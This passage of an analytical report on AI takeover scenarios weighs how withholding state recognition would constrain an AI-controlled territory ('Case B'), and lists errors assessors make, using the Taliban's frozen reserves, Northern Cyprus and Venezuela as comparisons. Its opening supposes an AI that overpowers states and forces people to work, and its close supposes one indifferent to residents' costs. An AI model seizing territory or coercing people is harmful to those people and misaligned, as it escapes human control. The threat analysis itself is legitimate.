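Cotra points out that an AI could also become strong enough to defeat states before it was self-sufficient. It might then force people in the places it controlled to work, and have no use for courts or immunity there. It would still want ways to pay chipmakers and make agreements in countries it did not control. The verdicts in the table would all be "irrelevant" only for an AI that was both stronger than states and self-sufficient.

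### Errors an assessor is likely to make

It is easy to mistake the effects of sanctions for those of non-recognition. In 2025, WTOP's *The Taliban have no legal right to multibillion dollar Afghan fund* reported a US watchdog's view that the Taliban had no right to the money because they were unrecognized and under sanctions. Asking what would happen if one of those reasons disappeared helps separate their effects.

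US recognition of the Taliban would probably not, by itself, release any of the Afghan reserves held in New York or in the Swiss fund. The reserves in New York would stay blocked under a 2022 executive order, which the president extended in January 2026 (Treasury OIG, 2026). The Taliban would also still be on a US terrorism list, which the Department of Defense (2026) lists separately from recognition. US officials told Reuters that the Treasury wanted reforms at the Afghan central bank before it would support payments from the Swiss fund (*Audit fails to win U.S. backing*, 2023).

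An assessor can also mistake the effects of a territory's own policies for effects of non-recognition. In Northern Cyprus, the number of permit requirements for imports rose from 64 in 2010 to 180 in 2020, although its diplomatic status did not change. The World Bank associates licensing requirements with 58 percent higher import prices. If an AI abolished such rules, Case B could become cheaper to run even if no more states recognized it.

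Substitutes are easy to overcount because several can depend on the same government. If an enterprise has companies in Delaware, Singapore and Luxembourg that all receive dollars through banks in New York, the United States could cut off the payments to all three. A better method than counting substitutes is to remove one government at a time and see what still works. In Case B, removing the sponsor leaves only 30 percent of the imports.

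Adding up benefits can cause a similar error. The World Bank (2026) resumed dealings with Venezuela because of the IMF's poll, so an assessor should not treat access to the two institutions as independent. Access also does not guarantee loans. The World Bank had last lent to Venezuela in 2005, years before dealings stopped, so not all of the missing lending since then should be counted as a loss from non-recognition.

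Finally, some of the country's costs may not matter to the AI. Most of the high estimate in Case B comes from residents paying more for food, fuel and other goods. An AI that did not care about residents might be concerned only with the extra $50 million to $200 million for chips. Governments that withhold recognition to pressure the AI could end up putting most of that pressure on residents.
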